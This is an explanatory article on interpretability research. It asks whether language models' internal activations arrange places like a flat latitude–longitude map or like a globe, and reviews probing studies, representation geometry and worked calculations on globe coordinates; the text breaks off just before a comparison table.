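# Do language models represent the Earth as a sphere or as a flat map?

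## What does it mean for a model's activations to have a shape?

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. When it processes the name of a city, it computes long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, have recovered the city's latitude and longitude from these numbers. The numbers might arrange cities as a wall map does, with Alaska and eastern Siberia at opposite ends, or as a globe does, with the two side by side. To find out which, we first have to define "arrangement" for lists of several thousand numbers.

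### From a place name to a point

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Its length is fixed for a given model, from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A token's activation at a given layer is the set of values in its list at that layer.

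Layers also carry information forward from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the end of "Los Angeles" can reflect both words. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) relied on this in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran each place name through Meta's Llama-2 models, sometimes with a short prompt in front, and saved the residual stream at the last token of the name. This gave them a table for each layer, with one row per place and one column per number in the stream. The tables had 4,096 columns for the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 for the largest. Their world list had 39,585 names.

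A row of two numbers gives the coordinates of a point on graph paper, and a row of three gives a point in a room. A row of 4,096 numbers gives a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the ordinary formulas for distance and angle still work in it. The rows of the table together form a cloud of points, and the "shape" of a model's activations is the shape of all or part of that cloud.

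Single columns mean little because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. A claim about shape therefore has to rest on properties that rotation doesn't change, such as the distances between points or the presence of a hole.

### Probes and principal components

A linear probe is a linear regression from activations to some known quantity. Suppose a model had a residual stream of only two numbers, a and b, and produced the activations below. The activations are invented, and the latitudes are rounded to the nearest ten degrees.

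| City | Activation (a, b) | True latitude | Predicted latitude | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (5, 2) | 60 | 60 | fitting |
| Cairo | (2, 2) | 30 | 30 | fitting |
| Nairobi | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | fitting |
| Madrid | (3, 1) | 40 | 35 | held out |
| Lagos | (1, 1) | 10 | 15 | held out |
| Harare | (−2, 2) | −20 | −10 | held out |

A regression on Oslo, Cairo and Nairobi gives the rule latitude = 10a + 5b, which fits all three cities exactly. The exact fit is not evidence for the rule, because a rule with two weights and a constant can match almost any three cities, whatever their activations. The rule has to be tested on the held-out cities, which were not used in the fit, and its errors there are 5, 5 and 10 degrees.

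R² puts such errors on a common scale. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the mean. The held-out latitudes have a mean of 10, and their squared deviations from it sum to 1800. The squared errors sum to 150, so R² = 1 − 150/1800, or about 0.92. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the mean every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

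A probe with thousands of weights instead of two can memorise its training data far more easily. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where A is the table of activations, Y holds the true coordinates and W the weights. The λ term penalises large weights. They also scored their probes on held-out names, and noted that a probe's success on these does not imply that the model uses the information.

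Principal components are computed without labels. The first is the direction in which the points spread most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those before it. For the six invented cities, the first principal component accounts for 70% of the variance and lies about 7° from the a-axis. Predicted latitude rises fastest in a direction about 27° from the a-axis. The two directions differ because the regression depends on latitude, while the principal components depend only on spread, whatever causes it. Researchers often draw a cloud by plotting its first two or three components, which leaves out structure in the remaining dimensions.

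### The circle of months

Much of the information in an activation has nothing to do with location. It includes the language of the name, whether the name belongs to a river or a town, and the words that came before. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) writes an activation x as a sum, x = φ(z) + η. Here z is the value of one concept, such as a month or a location, φ(z) is what that value contributes to the activation, and η is everything else. The points φ(z) for all values of z make up the concept's representation manifold. If φ is continuous and never sends two values to the same point, the manifold is a curve when the values of z form an interval, a loop when they form a circle, and a sheet when they form a rectangle.

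The months of the year are the standard example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 144 prompts of the form "Four months from January is", one for each starting month and each interval from one to twelve. At many layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two fairly small open models, the activations at the month token formed a circle when projected onto their first two principal components, rather than a line, which would have put December and January at opposite ends.

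To test whether the circle affected the answers, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to predict the position of each month m on a circle, (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)), rather than the month's number. They then moved an activation to another month's position and replaced the rest of it with an average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the full activation from a prompt with the other month. Llama 3 8B solved 143 of the 144 problems and Mistral 7B solved 125. OpenAI's much older GPT-2 solved only 10, although it had a month circle too, so a model can evidently represent the months as a circle without being able to solve the problems.

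"Circle" is also a simplification. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the months from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that the ring also moves up and down along the third component, which the usual two-dimensional plot leaves out. There is a similar ring in word embeddings, which are simpler models that learn one list of numbers per word from how often words appear near each other. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, call it a "Pringle", after the saddle-shaped crisp, with a circular base and a wave on top. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) cautions against dismissing the wave as noise, because the smaller components may give the points their correct distances.

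A circle can be described by a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, but Engels and colleagues define features in a way that makes it a single two-dimensional feature rather than two separate ones. They call a feature of several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or into parts that never occur together. Otherwise it is irreducible. On a circle x² + y² = 1, fixing x leaves at most two possible values of y, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence. Real activations never fit the definition exactly, so they measure degrees of reducibility, and they concede that the result is partly subjective and purely statistical.

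Their own example of a feature that does split is the latitude and longitude of places. The example assumes a flat map, and it is reasonable if the map is rectangular and places are scattered evenly over it. It would fail for a globe, where the three coordinates of a point obey x² + y² + z² = 1 and so constrain one another, much as the two coordinates of the circle do.

### Readout, geometry and topology

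A linear probe can predict a quantity with a high R² even when the activations for its values don't lie along a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width, a task that requires a running count of the characters on the current line. A linear probe for that count reached an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. If the averages had lain on a line, one principal component would have captured nearly all their variance, but it took six to capture 95%. In the first three components, the averages traced a twisting curve much like a helix.

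A linear readout can recover a quantity exactly even when the points lie on a curve. For example, the points (cos t, sin t, t) wind around an axis, but their third coordinate is t. The readout depends only on position along a single direction, so movement at right angles to that direction doesn't change the score. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the mean of a model's output distribution is locally decodable even though the underlying representation bends substantially.

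A low probe score can also mislead, because it may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong target. If the months lie on a flat circle, no single direction recovers the month's number, because nearly every position along any direction matches two different points on the circle. A probe for the number would therefore do poorly on the same activations where a probe for the cosine and sine of the month's angle would do well.

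One way to study the geometry of activations, meaning their distances and curvature, is to write each candidate shape as a formula for distance. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) do this in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They scale the dates of the year to run from 0 to 1 and write δ for the difference between two dates. On a line the distance is δ, so 1 January and 31 December are 1 unit apart. On a circle the distance is the chord, 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), which is nearly 0 for the same two dates. For each formula, they look for a linear projection of the activations whose distances match it, then measure the mismatch on held-out points. Calendar dates gave a clear circle. Rival shapes often get similar scores, so they use repeated cross-validation and significance tests to distinguish them.

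Topology describes the properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching without tearing or gluing, such as how many pieces it has, whether it has holes and whether it has an edge. It ignores distance. Modell and colleagues found an example in how GPT-2 represents the years of the twentieth century. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation of 0.97, as one would expect of a timeline with two ends, but recent years were further apart. Distances along the curve fitted a logarithmic scale counted back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. An even timeline and a logarithmic one have the same topology, so the order of the years could not show which one fits GPT-2's representation.

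Topological claims have their own weakness because data come as separate points. Twelve points form a loop only when someone joins them, and researchers often decide in advance how to do that. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses a closed curve for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages. Those choices are sensible, but they make the closure an assumption of the analysis rather than a finding. Testing inputs that fall between the points helps. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday" and found that the activations shifted around the weekday circle towards the next day.

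### Three candidates for places

For physical space, Modell allows the concept itself to be either a plane or a sphere. The activations could take at least three forms.

A flat map is linear in latitude and longitude. A place contributes c + lat · u + lon · v, where c is a constant and u and v are fixed directions, so all the points lie in one plane. The map has an edge where longitude jumps from 180° to −180°. Suva in Fiji and Apia in Samoa are on opposite sides of that line, so they are about 10 degrees of longitude apart on the Earth but about 350 apart on the map.

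Specifying a position on a curved sheet also takes two numbers, but the sheet bends through further dimensions, as the curve of character counts does. It still has an edge, like the flat map. The two are topologically the same and differ only in their geometry.

A closed surface such as a sphere is finite but has no edge, and a path that keeps going east comes back to where it began. A curved surface is not necessarily closed, because a sheet can bend almost into a ball and still leave a narrow gap down the Pacific. Distances among cities in Europe and Africa would then be nearly the same as on a true sphere, and only distances among places close to the gap would be noticeably different.

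## What did the latitude and longitude probes find?

Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to try to extract a map of the world from a language model, and several later studies reuse their data. The probes recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of most places. The finding has held up, but it shows that probes can read coordinates from the activations, which is only indirect evidence about the shape of those activations.

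### Three lists of places

The world list came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and includes towns, natural features such as the Caspian Sea, and structures such as St. Peter's Basilica. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, to leave out places that a model had probably never learned about. The list therefore leans towards the English-speaking world, and it has many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. About a quarter of the names ended in a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark reordered these names, turning "Dallas County, Iowa" into "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token would not just be the name of a state. A second list had 29,997 places in the contiguous United States, including counties, colleges and zip codes. A third had 19,838 places in New York City,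 such as schools, churches and bridges.

They probed three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and six smaller models from Pythia, an open family made for research. They trained a separate probe on each layer of each model. Accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It also rose with model size. Llama-2 did far better than Pythia, probably because it was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text and Pythia on 300 billion. The table gives R² on held-out names for the linear probe and then a nonlinear one, 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model.

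| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.219 / 0.204 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.237 / 0.230 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.911 / 0.926 | 0.864 / 0.869 | 0.359 / 0.312 |

At world scale, an R² of about 0.9 still allows large errors. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the experiment on Llama-2 7B and came within about 0.01 of the published score. The median error on about 6,000 held-out places was 758 km, more than the distance from Paris to Marseille. Errors of this size barely lower the score because longitudes vary so much across the world.

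Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the text in front of the name. Asking the 70B model for the place's latitude and longitude barely changed the probe's scores, and neither did a hint that the place was in the United States or New York. The model evidently represents the location whenever it processes the name, even if the text doesn't require it. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in all capitals lowered them by less.

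### What "linear" meant

Gurnee and Tegmark call the representation of space linear because weighted sums of the numbers in an activation predict latitude and longitude well. The scores support only their more modest wording, that the coordinates are "at the very least" linearly decodable.

The probes were trained to predict latitude and longitude, so they return two numbers for every activation. The world maps in the paper plot these numbers, with longitude across and latitude up. The maps would be flat even if the activations formed a perfect globe, though they might be distorted, so their flatness is not evidence about how the model represents the Earth. The training target also puts Suva and Apia at opposite edges of the map, although they are close on the globe, so the fit penalises any probe that places them together.

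The comparison with nonlinear probes looks like a better test of flatness. Gurnee and Tegmark used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which can learn curved rules as well as straight ones. If the coordinates had been available only through a curved rule, the network would have scored much higher than the linear probe. It scored at most 0.02 higher on the two larger lists and slightly lower on New York. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that models represent space linearly.

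This result is strong evidence that a linear probe misses little of what a modest nonlinear one can find, but a linear probe can also work well on a curved shape, as it did for the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose a model put every city at the point (lat, lon, lat²/30). A linear probe could read off the first two coordinates, ignore the third and score a perfect 1, which no nonlinear probe could beat, even though the surface would be curved like a trough. Three cities on one meridian at latitudes 0°, 30° and 60° would have third coordinates of 0, 30 and 120. The distance from the first to the second would be √(30² + 30²), or about 42, and from the second to the third √(30² + 90²), or about 95, although both steps cover 30° of latitude. The probes did not measure distances between activations, so they could not have detected this difference.

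The nonlinear probe was not very sensitive either. A network of this kind can closely approximate a linear rule, so its lower scores on New York must come from the difficulty of fitting it to limited data. If that difficulty can push its scores below the linear probe's, it could easily miss a mild curvature. On the world list, it scored slightly higher than the linear probe at every model size. The gain was between 0.015 and 0.020, which explains 13% to 19% of the variance that the linear probe left unexplained. Some of that gain might come from curvature, but it might equally come from the network pulling places towards the centres of their countries, and the scores don't distinguish the two.

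*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) tested models that had learned a map from descriptions of local places. Nonlinear probes recovered positions from these models clearly more accurately than linear probes did. Linear readability is therefore not automatic, which makes Gurnee and Tegmark's result a real finding about models trained on ordinary text.

Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the k largest principal components of the activations. As k grew, the rank correlation between predicted and true coordinates climbed much faster than R². A few components were enough to put places in roughly the right order, but getting their positions right took many more. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model has its own coordinate system, which the probe needs extra parameters to convert into degrees. Part of the gap arises because the R² of a well-calibrated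 linear prediction is about the square of its correlation with the truth, so a correlation of 0.7 gives an R² of only 0.49. But a stretched or bent map would also produce the right order with the wrong spacing, as happened with the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The first several components mostly separated types of place, such as towns and structures, so a plot of the top two or three would not have revealed the map.

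### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a model could also give a high probe score without arranging places in space. Suppose the activation for a place contains a separate on-off feature for each country. The probe could assign each feature the coordinates of the middle of its country and add up the values for the features that are on. It would then put every French town in the middle of France, and the plot would look like a world map. But if the features were equally strong and at right angles to one another, France would be as far from Belgium as from Japan in the activations. All the geography in the plot would have come from the labels used to train the probe.

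Barenholtz calculated how well one could predict a place's coordinates from its true country alone, without using the model's activations. Guessing the average position of the places in that country gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any Llama-2 probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the alternative by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data and then predicting where its places are. They measured proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a given place's true location than its own predicted position is. A perfect score is 0, and chance gives 0.5. For Llama-2 70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. It rose from 0.121 to 0.188 for missing US states, and for missing boroughs of New York it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. The probe tended to place a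 missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real spatial representation, because broader features, such as one for a whole region of the world, would give the same pattern.

Leaving out whole continents is a harder test. When Barenholtz did this with Llama-2 7B, the pooled R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so guessing the average position of all places would have been more accurate. With the Americas left out, the median longitude error was 152.5°, about the difference in longitude between Chicago and Uzbekistan.

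That failure counts against a strict flat map. Such a map has the same directions for latitude and longitude everywhere, so a probe fitted to the other continents should also work in the Americas. On a globe or a bent sheet, the directions change from place to place, so the probe might not carry over. The test is not decisive, though, because a probe may also rely on things that correlate with longitude in Asia and Europe, such as language. These would cause errors in the Americas even if the model had a flat map. The probe would also fail if the model had separate features for countries.

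Barenholtz found better evidence that the model represents more than which country each place is in. The standard probe on Llama-2 7B ordered places within the same country only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz then removed from the activations everything that a linear rule could predict from the country. As expected, the worldwide R² fell to 0.01 or less, but a new probe trained on what was left ordered places within countries better, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The standard probe therefore misses some of the local geography in the activations, probably because its training mainly reduces errors of thousands of kilometres.

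A model might also use one latitude direction for cities and an unrelated one for lakes, and a probe trained on both could add the two together. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one type of place at a time. For Llama-2 70B on the world list, the proximity error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the directions learned from other types largely carried over.

They conjecture that the underlying structure is a mesh of reference points at several scales, in which a model represents each place as a weighted combination of the nearest points. Larger models would have more points, including some for neighbourhoods within cities. Such a mesh could cover a plane, a curved sheet or a sphere equally well.

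### What the names give away

Some of the score comes from the spelling of the names. Letters alone often distinguish a Welsh village from a Japanese one. Garg (2026) measured this in *How High Is 0.6?* by predicting coordinates from counts of two- to four-letter sequences in each name, without a language model. The R² was 0.61 for the world list, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York.

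On the world and US lists, the Llama-2 probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between those baselines and a perfect score, so at that scale the models add a great deal of location information beyond what the spelling provides. The New York scores show no such gain. Llama-2 7B scored 0.219, below the baseline, and Llama-2 70B scored 0.359, within the baseline's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark had taken the largest model's better result as a sign that bigger models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities, but Garg points out that the bigger model may just make better use of borough names and street numbers.

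Word statistics provide still more information about location. Barenholtz ran the same probe on static word embeddings, the simpler kind of model that also produces a ring of months. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, which remove any doubt about which place a name refers to, reached 0.79 for both coordinates, level with Pythia 2.8B and about 0.1 below Llama-2 7B on the same places. The difference from Llama-2 is much larger in kilometres, with a median error of 2,448 km for the article vectors and 758 km for Llama-2. Word associations alone are therefore enough to produce a coarse map of the world. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the success of linear probes on cities to regularities in those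 associations.

Even an untrained network can score well above zero on a coordinate probe, at least in a specialised model. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear readout from a trained model predicted the coordinates of held-out Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988. The same readout on a randomly initialised copy of the architecture still reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

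### Neurons that respond to location

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs of use in individual neurons. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that takes its input from one direction in the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds the result back along another direction. They searched for neurons whose input or output direction was close to a probe's, and found some that predict location fairly well on their own, across all the types of place in the data. Because no one trained these neurons on coordinates, they are harder to dismiss than a probe with thousands of fitted weights.

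They then intervened on a few neurons in Llama-2 7B. The clearest result concerns time. They gave the model prompts saying that a certain song, film or book "was written in 19" and fixed one neuron at a range of values, which changed the decade the model predicted next. They used nine other neurons from the same layer as a comparison.

For space, they only switched neurons off, setting each of two space neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles. For each, they listed the ten contexts where next-token prediction worsened most. For one neuron, all ten contexts were about climate, and most called for a code from the Köppen climate classification. For the other, the correct next token was "Europe" in five of the ten. In a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.971. If the loss is in the usual natural-logarithm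 units, the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its former value.

Gurnee and Tegmark regard the neurons as very strong evidence that the model has learned and uses spatial features. The ablations show that both neurons affect predictions related to geography. But the contexts are only the ten where ablating each neuron hurt predictions most, there is no comparison to other neurons, and knowing that Etna is in Europe does not require a map. Nobody edited the activations to move a place north and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. The neurons also provide little evidence about whether the model represents the Earth as a sphere or a flat map, because a globe also has a direction that rises with latitude, the axis through its poles.

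De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, used a method that does not involve predicting coordinates. They ran about 20,000 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four north-eastern US states through Mistral 7B, and took 4,096 numbers from each of three layers. For each number they calculated Moran's I, a statistic that is near 0 when values are scattered at random over a region and approaches 1 when neighbouring places have similar values. Moran's I was at least 0.3 for 1,841 of the 12,288 numbers, or 15%. Many of these responded to several unrelated areas. One was high for both New York State and Northern Ireland and very low for northern Italy.

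Some of this clustering comes from the prompts. Each prompt gave the country, province or state after the place name, so neighbouring places often shared words, and De Sabbata and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens, including the shared ones. Other patterns covered areas that no prompt mentioned. To separate the overlapping patterns, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of many features, most of them zero. One feature picked out the whole of southern Italy, although the prompts named only provinces.

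Only 67 of the 32,768 features passed the same test for spatial clustering, and De Sabbata and colleagues infer that the model's geographical information is sparse and diffuse. Yet 99.53% of the features stayed at zero for every place name, so only about 150 were ever active, and close to half of those were spatial. A feature for southern Italy is at least as consistent with Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about regional membership as with a continuous map. The data included no places in Asia, Africa or the Pacific, so they could not show how the regions of the world join up.

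### Smaller, older and newer models

Earlier work had found much less geographic information in language models. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for the positions of 3,527 large cities and of countries. The average error was 2,500 to 5,000 km, often small enough to identify the continent. For cities, a linear probe on the larger BERT model had 56% less error than a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 36% for GPT-2 and 50% for Word2Vec, a static embedding, though a nonlinear probe raised the Word2Vec figure to 67%. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models had learned limited geographic information, which Gurnee and Tegmark attributed to model size, since the largest had 345 million parameters.

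In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) used the same world list and a linear probe on model families from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-2. Even tiny models gave a recognisable map, and accuracy rose steadily with size. Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more inputs. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out as the cause by joining each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. But a copy gives a linear probe no new information, so this check is weak. Barenholtz ran a better check by cutting Llama-2 7B's activations from 4,096 dimensions to 300, the same as the static embeddings. This lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02.

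In Pythia 1B, Godey and colleagues found that the probes' errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors fell on every continent as models grew, but they became more unequal between countries. They were somewhat lower for countries whose names appear often in the training text, and were unrelated to a place's population. The large errors in Oceania make it harder to tell whether the models represent a flat map or a globe, because the two differ most across the Pacific.

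The highest scores on the world list in these studies still date from 2023, when Llama-2 70B reached 0.911 with a linear probe and 0.926 with a nonlinear one. Since then, Garg has worked from the published Llama-2 scores, and Barenholtz has probed Llama-2 7B and Pythia 2.8B. Most evidence on newer models comes from their answers to questions. *GPSBench* (2026) gave 14 models a pair of coordinates and asked what was there. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time, the right province 72.9% and the right city 23.0%. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. The drop from country to city resembles the one in the probes, although answering a question about coordinates is a different task from encoding the position of a named place.

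Within cities, newer models do poorly too. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Chu, Wang and colleagues asked three recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates. Before any extra training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored worse than descriptions drawn at random from the training set, and Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly better. The scores measure similarity to the wording of Airbnb listings, which probably puts models at a disadvantage before they have been trained on the listings for this task. After that training, all three did much better on locations they had seen. For parts of the city left out of training, they predicted descriptions better when given each location as a continuous vector instead of as coordinates written in text.

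## What evidence would tell a sphere from a flat map?

A linear probe can read latitude and longitude from a model's activations, but a flat map and a globe would allow much the same readout. We can calculate the difference from geometry, without running a model. The calculations below mostly assume that places are spread evenly over the Earth, because that case has exact answers.

### Globe coordinates and two kinds of distance

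Picture the Earth as a ball of radius 1 with three axes through its centre. The x-axis comes out where the equator meets the Greenwich meridian, in the Gulf of Guinea. The y-axis comes out on the equator at 90° E, in the Indian Ocean, and the z-axis at the North Pole. The globe coordinates of a place are then

x = cos(lat)cos(lon), y = cos(lat)sin(lon), z = sin(lat).

*n-vector explained*, a guide from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), recommends using the same three numbers instead of latitude and longitude in navigation software when calculations may involve any part of the Earth.

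The capitals of Fiji and Samoa show why. The CIA's profile of Fiji puts Suva at 18°08′ S, 178°25′ E, and the CIA's profile of Samoa puts Apia at 13°49′ S, 171°46′ W. In decimal degrees and globe coordinates:

| City | Latitude | Longitude | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suva | −18.1 | 178.4 | −0.950 | 0.026 | −0.311 |
| Apia | −13.8 | −171.8 | −0.961 | −0.139 | −0.239 |

The longitudes differ by 350°, but all three globe coordinates are close. The chord distance, measured in a straight line through the Earth, is √(0.011² + 0.165² + 0.072²), or 0.181 Earth radii, which is about 1,152 km. The great-circle distance follows the surface. If θ is the angle between the two cities as seen from the Earth's centre, the chord is 2 sin(θ/2) radii and the great-circle distance is θ radii, with θ in radians. Here θ is 10.4°, so the great-circle distance is about 1,154 km.

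The chord and the great-circle distance are almost equal for nearby places, but the difference grows as places get further apart. For two points on opposite sides of the Earth, the chord is about 12,700 km and the great-circle distance is about 20,000 km.

The difference between chords, which run straight through the Earth, and great-circle distances, which follow its surface, matters when researchers compare distances on the Earth with straight-line distances between activations. If a model placed cities on a perfectly round sphere, the straight-line distances would match the chords. They could not match great-circle distances exactly in any number of dimensions. Four points on the equator, at 0°, 90° E, 180° and 90° W, show why. The point at 90° E is a quarter-turn from both 0° and 180°, which are half a turn apart. Straight lines can have those lengths only if the point at 90° E lies exactly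 halfway between the other two. The same is true of the point at 90° W, so the two points would coincide, although they should be half a turn apart. Chords avoid this problem because the four points form a square. Activation distances may still correlate strongly with great-circle distances, but an imperfect match is no evidence against a sphere.

### Why two dimensions are too few

If a representation gave every place on the equator a single number that changed continuously with longitude, at least one pair of opposite places would share a number. Moving from any place to the opposite point swaps the two, so the difference between their numbers changes sign. Because that difference changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere along the way, where the two numbers are equal.

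The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which Karol Borsuk proved in 1933, extends this result to the whole sphere. Any continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. For example, if temperature and air pressure vary continuously, some pair of opposite points on the Earth always has the same temperature and the same pressure. Similarly, keeping only x and y from the globe coordinates sends both poles to (0, 0).

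A representation with only two numbers per place must either give different places the same two numbers or give some neighboring places very different numbers. Three numbers, x, y and z, avoid both problems because they change continuously across the globe and no two places share all three.

A latitude–longitude chart gives different places different points, but it splits the globe along the 180° meridian, so nearby places on either side of that line appear at opposite edges. Suva and Apia, which are near each other in the South Pacific, are 350° apart on the chart, while London and Auckland, almost on opposite sides of the Earth, are only about 196° apart.

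This edge causes problems in software. *The GeoJSON Format* (Butler et al., 2016), a standard for geographic data files, uses Fiji as an example. A box around islands on both sides of the 180° meridian covers 5° of longitude, but swapping its eastern and western limits makes it cover the other 355°. The standard recommends splitting in two any shape that crosses the meridian. According to FFI, the computers of twelve F-22 fighter aircraft crashed when the aircraft crossed the meridian in 2007.

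The edge of the chart is the 180° meridian, not the International Date Line, which bends around countries. Suva and Apia have been on the same side of the Date Line since Samoa moved to its western side in 2011, though they are on opposite sides of the meridian.

The chart also fails at the poles, where longitude is undefined. Its whole top edge represents a single point, the North Pole. Globe coordinates avoid both this problem and the break at 180°, as Gade explains in *A Non-singular Horizontal Position Representation* (2010). The sine and cosine of longitude change smoothly across 180°, and cos(lat) is zero at the poles, so the value of longitude doesn't matter there.

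The theorem is limited as evidence about a language model because it applies to continuous maps of the entire sphere, whereas a researcher tests a finite list of places, and any finite list fits on a plane with no two places at the same point. A flat map can also have its tear where there are few places to reveal it. The United Nations emblem, for example, shows a map centred on the North Pole. On a complete map of that kind, distance from the centre gives the angle from the pole, direction gives longitude, and the South Pole becomes the outer rim. Suva and Apia are still close together on this map, about 19° apart instead of the true 10°. The large distortions are in the far south, and Cape Town and Sydney, 99° apart on the globe, are about 227° apart on the map. So finding Suva next to Apia in a model's activations would count against the latitude–longitude chart, but it would not rule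 out every flat map.

### How well each shape imitates the other

If a model's activations contained a place's Cartesian coordinates x, y and z and nothing else about its location, a linear probe for latitude and longitude would still do fairly well, and we could calculate its R² exactly.

Three facts about evenly spread points make this possible. Longitude is equally likely to take any value and is independent of latitude. Equally thick horizontal slices of a sphere have equal surface area, so z is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The coordinates x, y and z are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1/3, because x² + y² + z² = 1 and the points are spread the same way in every direction.

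If only one coordinate correlates with the target, the R² of the best linear prediction is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. Latitude correlates only with z. With angles in radians:

- the covariance is the mean of lat · sin(lat), which is π/8
- the variance of latitude is π²/4 − 2, or about 0.467
- R² = (π/8)² / (0.467 × 1/3), or about 0.99

Over the inhabited world, latitude is nearly proportional to its sine (z on a unit sphere), so it is hard to distinguish the two with a probe. The best linear rule, latitude ≈ 67.5° × z, is within 4° of the true latitude everywhere between 65° S and 65° N.

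Longitude correlates only with y:

- the covariance is the mean of cos(lat) times the mean of lon · sin(lon), which is π/4 × 1
- the variance of longitude is π²/3
- R² = (π/4)² / (π²/3 × 1/3) = 9/16, or about 0.56

This time the best rule is longitude ≈ 135° × y, and its errors are very uneven. It puts Suva at about 4° E and Apia at about 19° W, though both are close to the 180° meridian. On a globe, y is close to zero near both the Greenwich meridian and the 180° meridian, so a rule that depends only on y gives similar longitudes to places near either one.

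Now suppose the activations contained only latitude and longitude, and a researcher tried to predict the globe coordinates from them. Squared correlation is the same in both directions, so latitude predicts z with an R² of 0.99 and longitude predicts y with an R² of 9/16. The R² for x is exactly 0. Longitude doesn't help because, at any given latitude, x is the same at 100° E as at 100° W, so any upward slope on one side of the map cancels a downward slope on the other. Latitude doesn't help either, since x is the same at 40° N as at 40° S.

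The table compares these figures with those for three other arrangements. The first is the flat map centred on the North Pole. The second is a tube, with latitude running along it and longitude around it, so that each place has the coordinates lat, cos(lon) and sin(lon). The third has no geometry, only eight on-off labels, one for each of the regions bounded by the equator and the meridians at 0°, 90° E, 180° and 90° W. Each entry is the R² of the best linear readout for evenly spread places.

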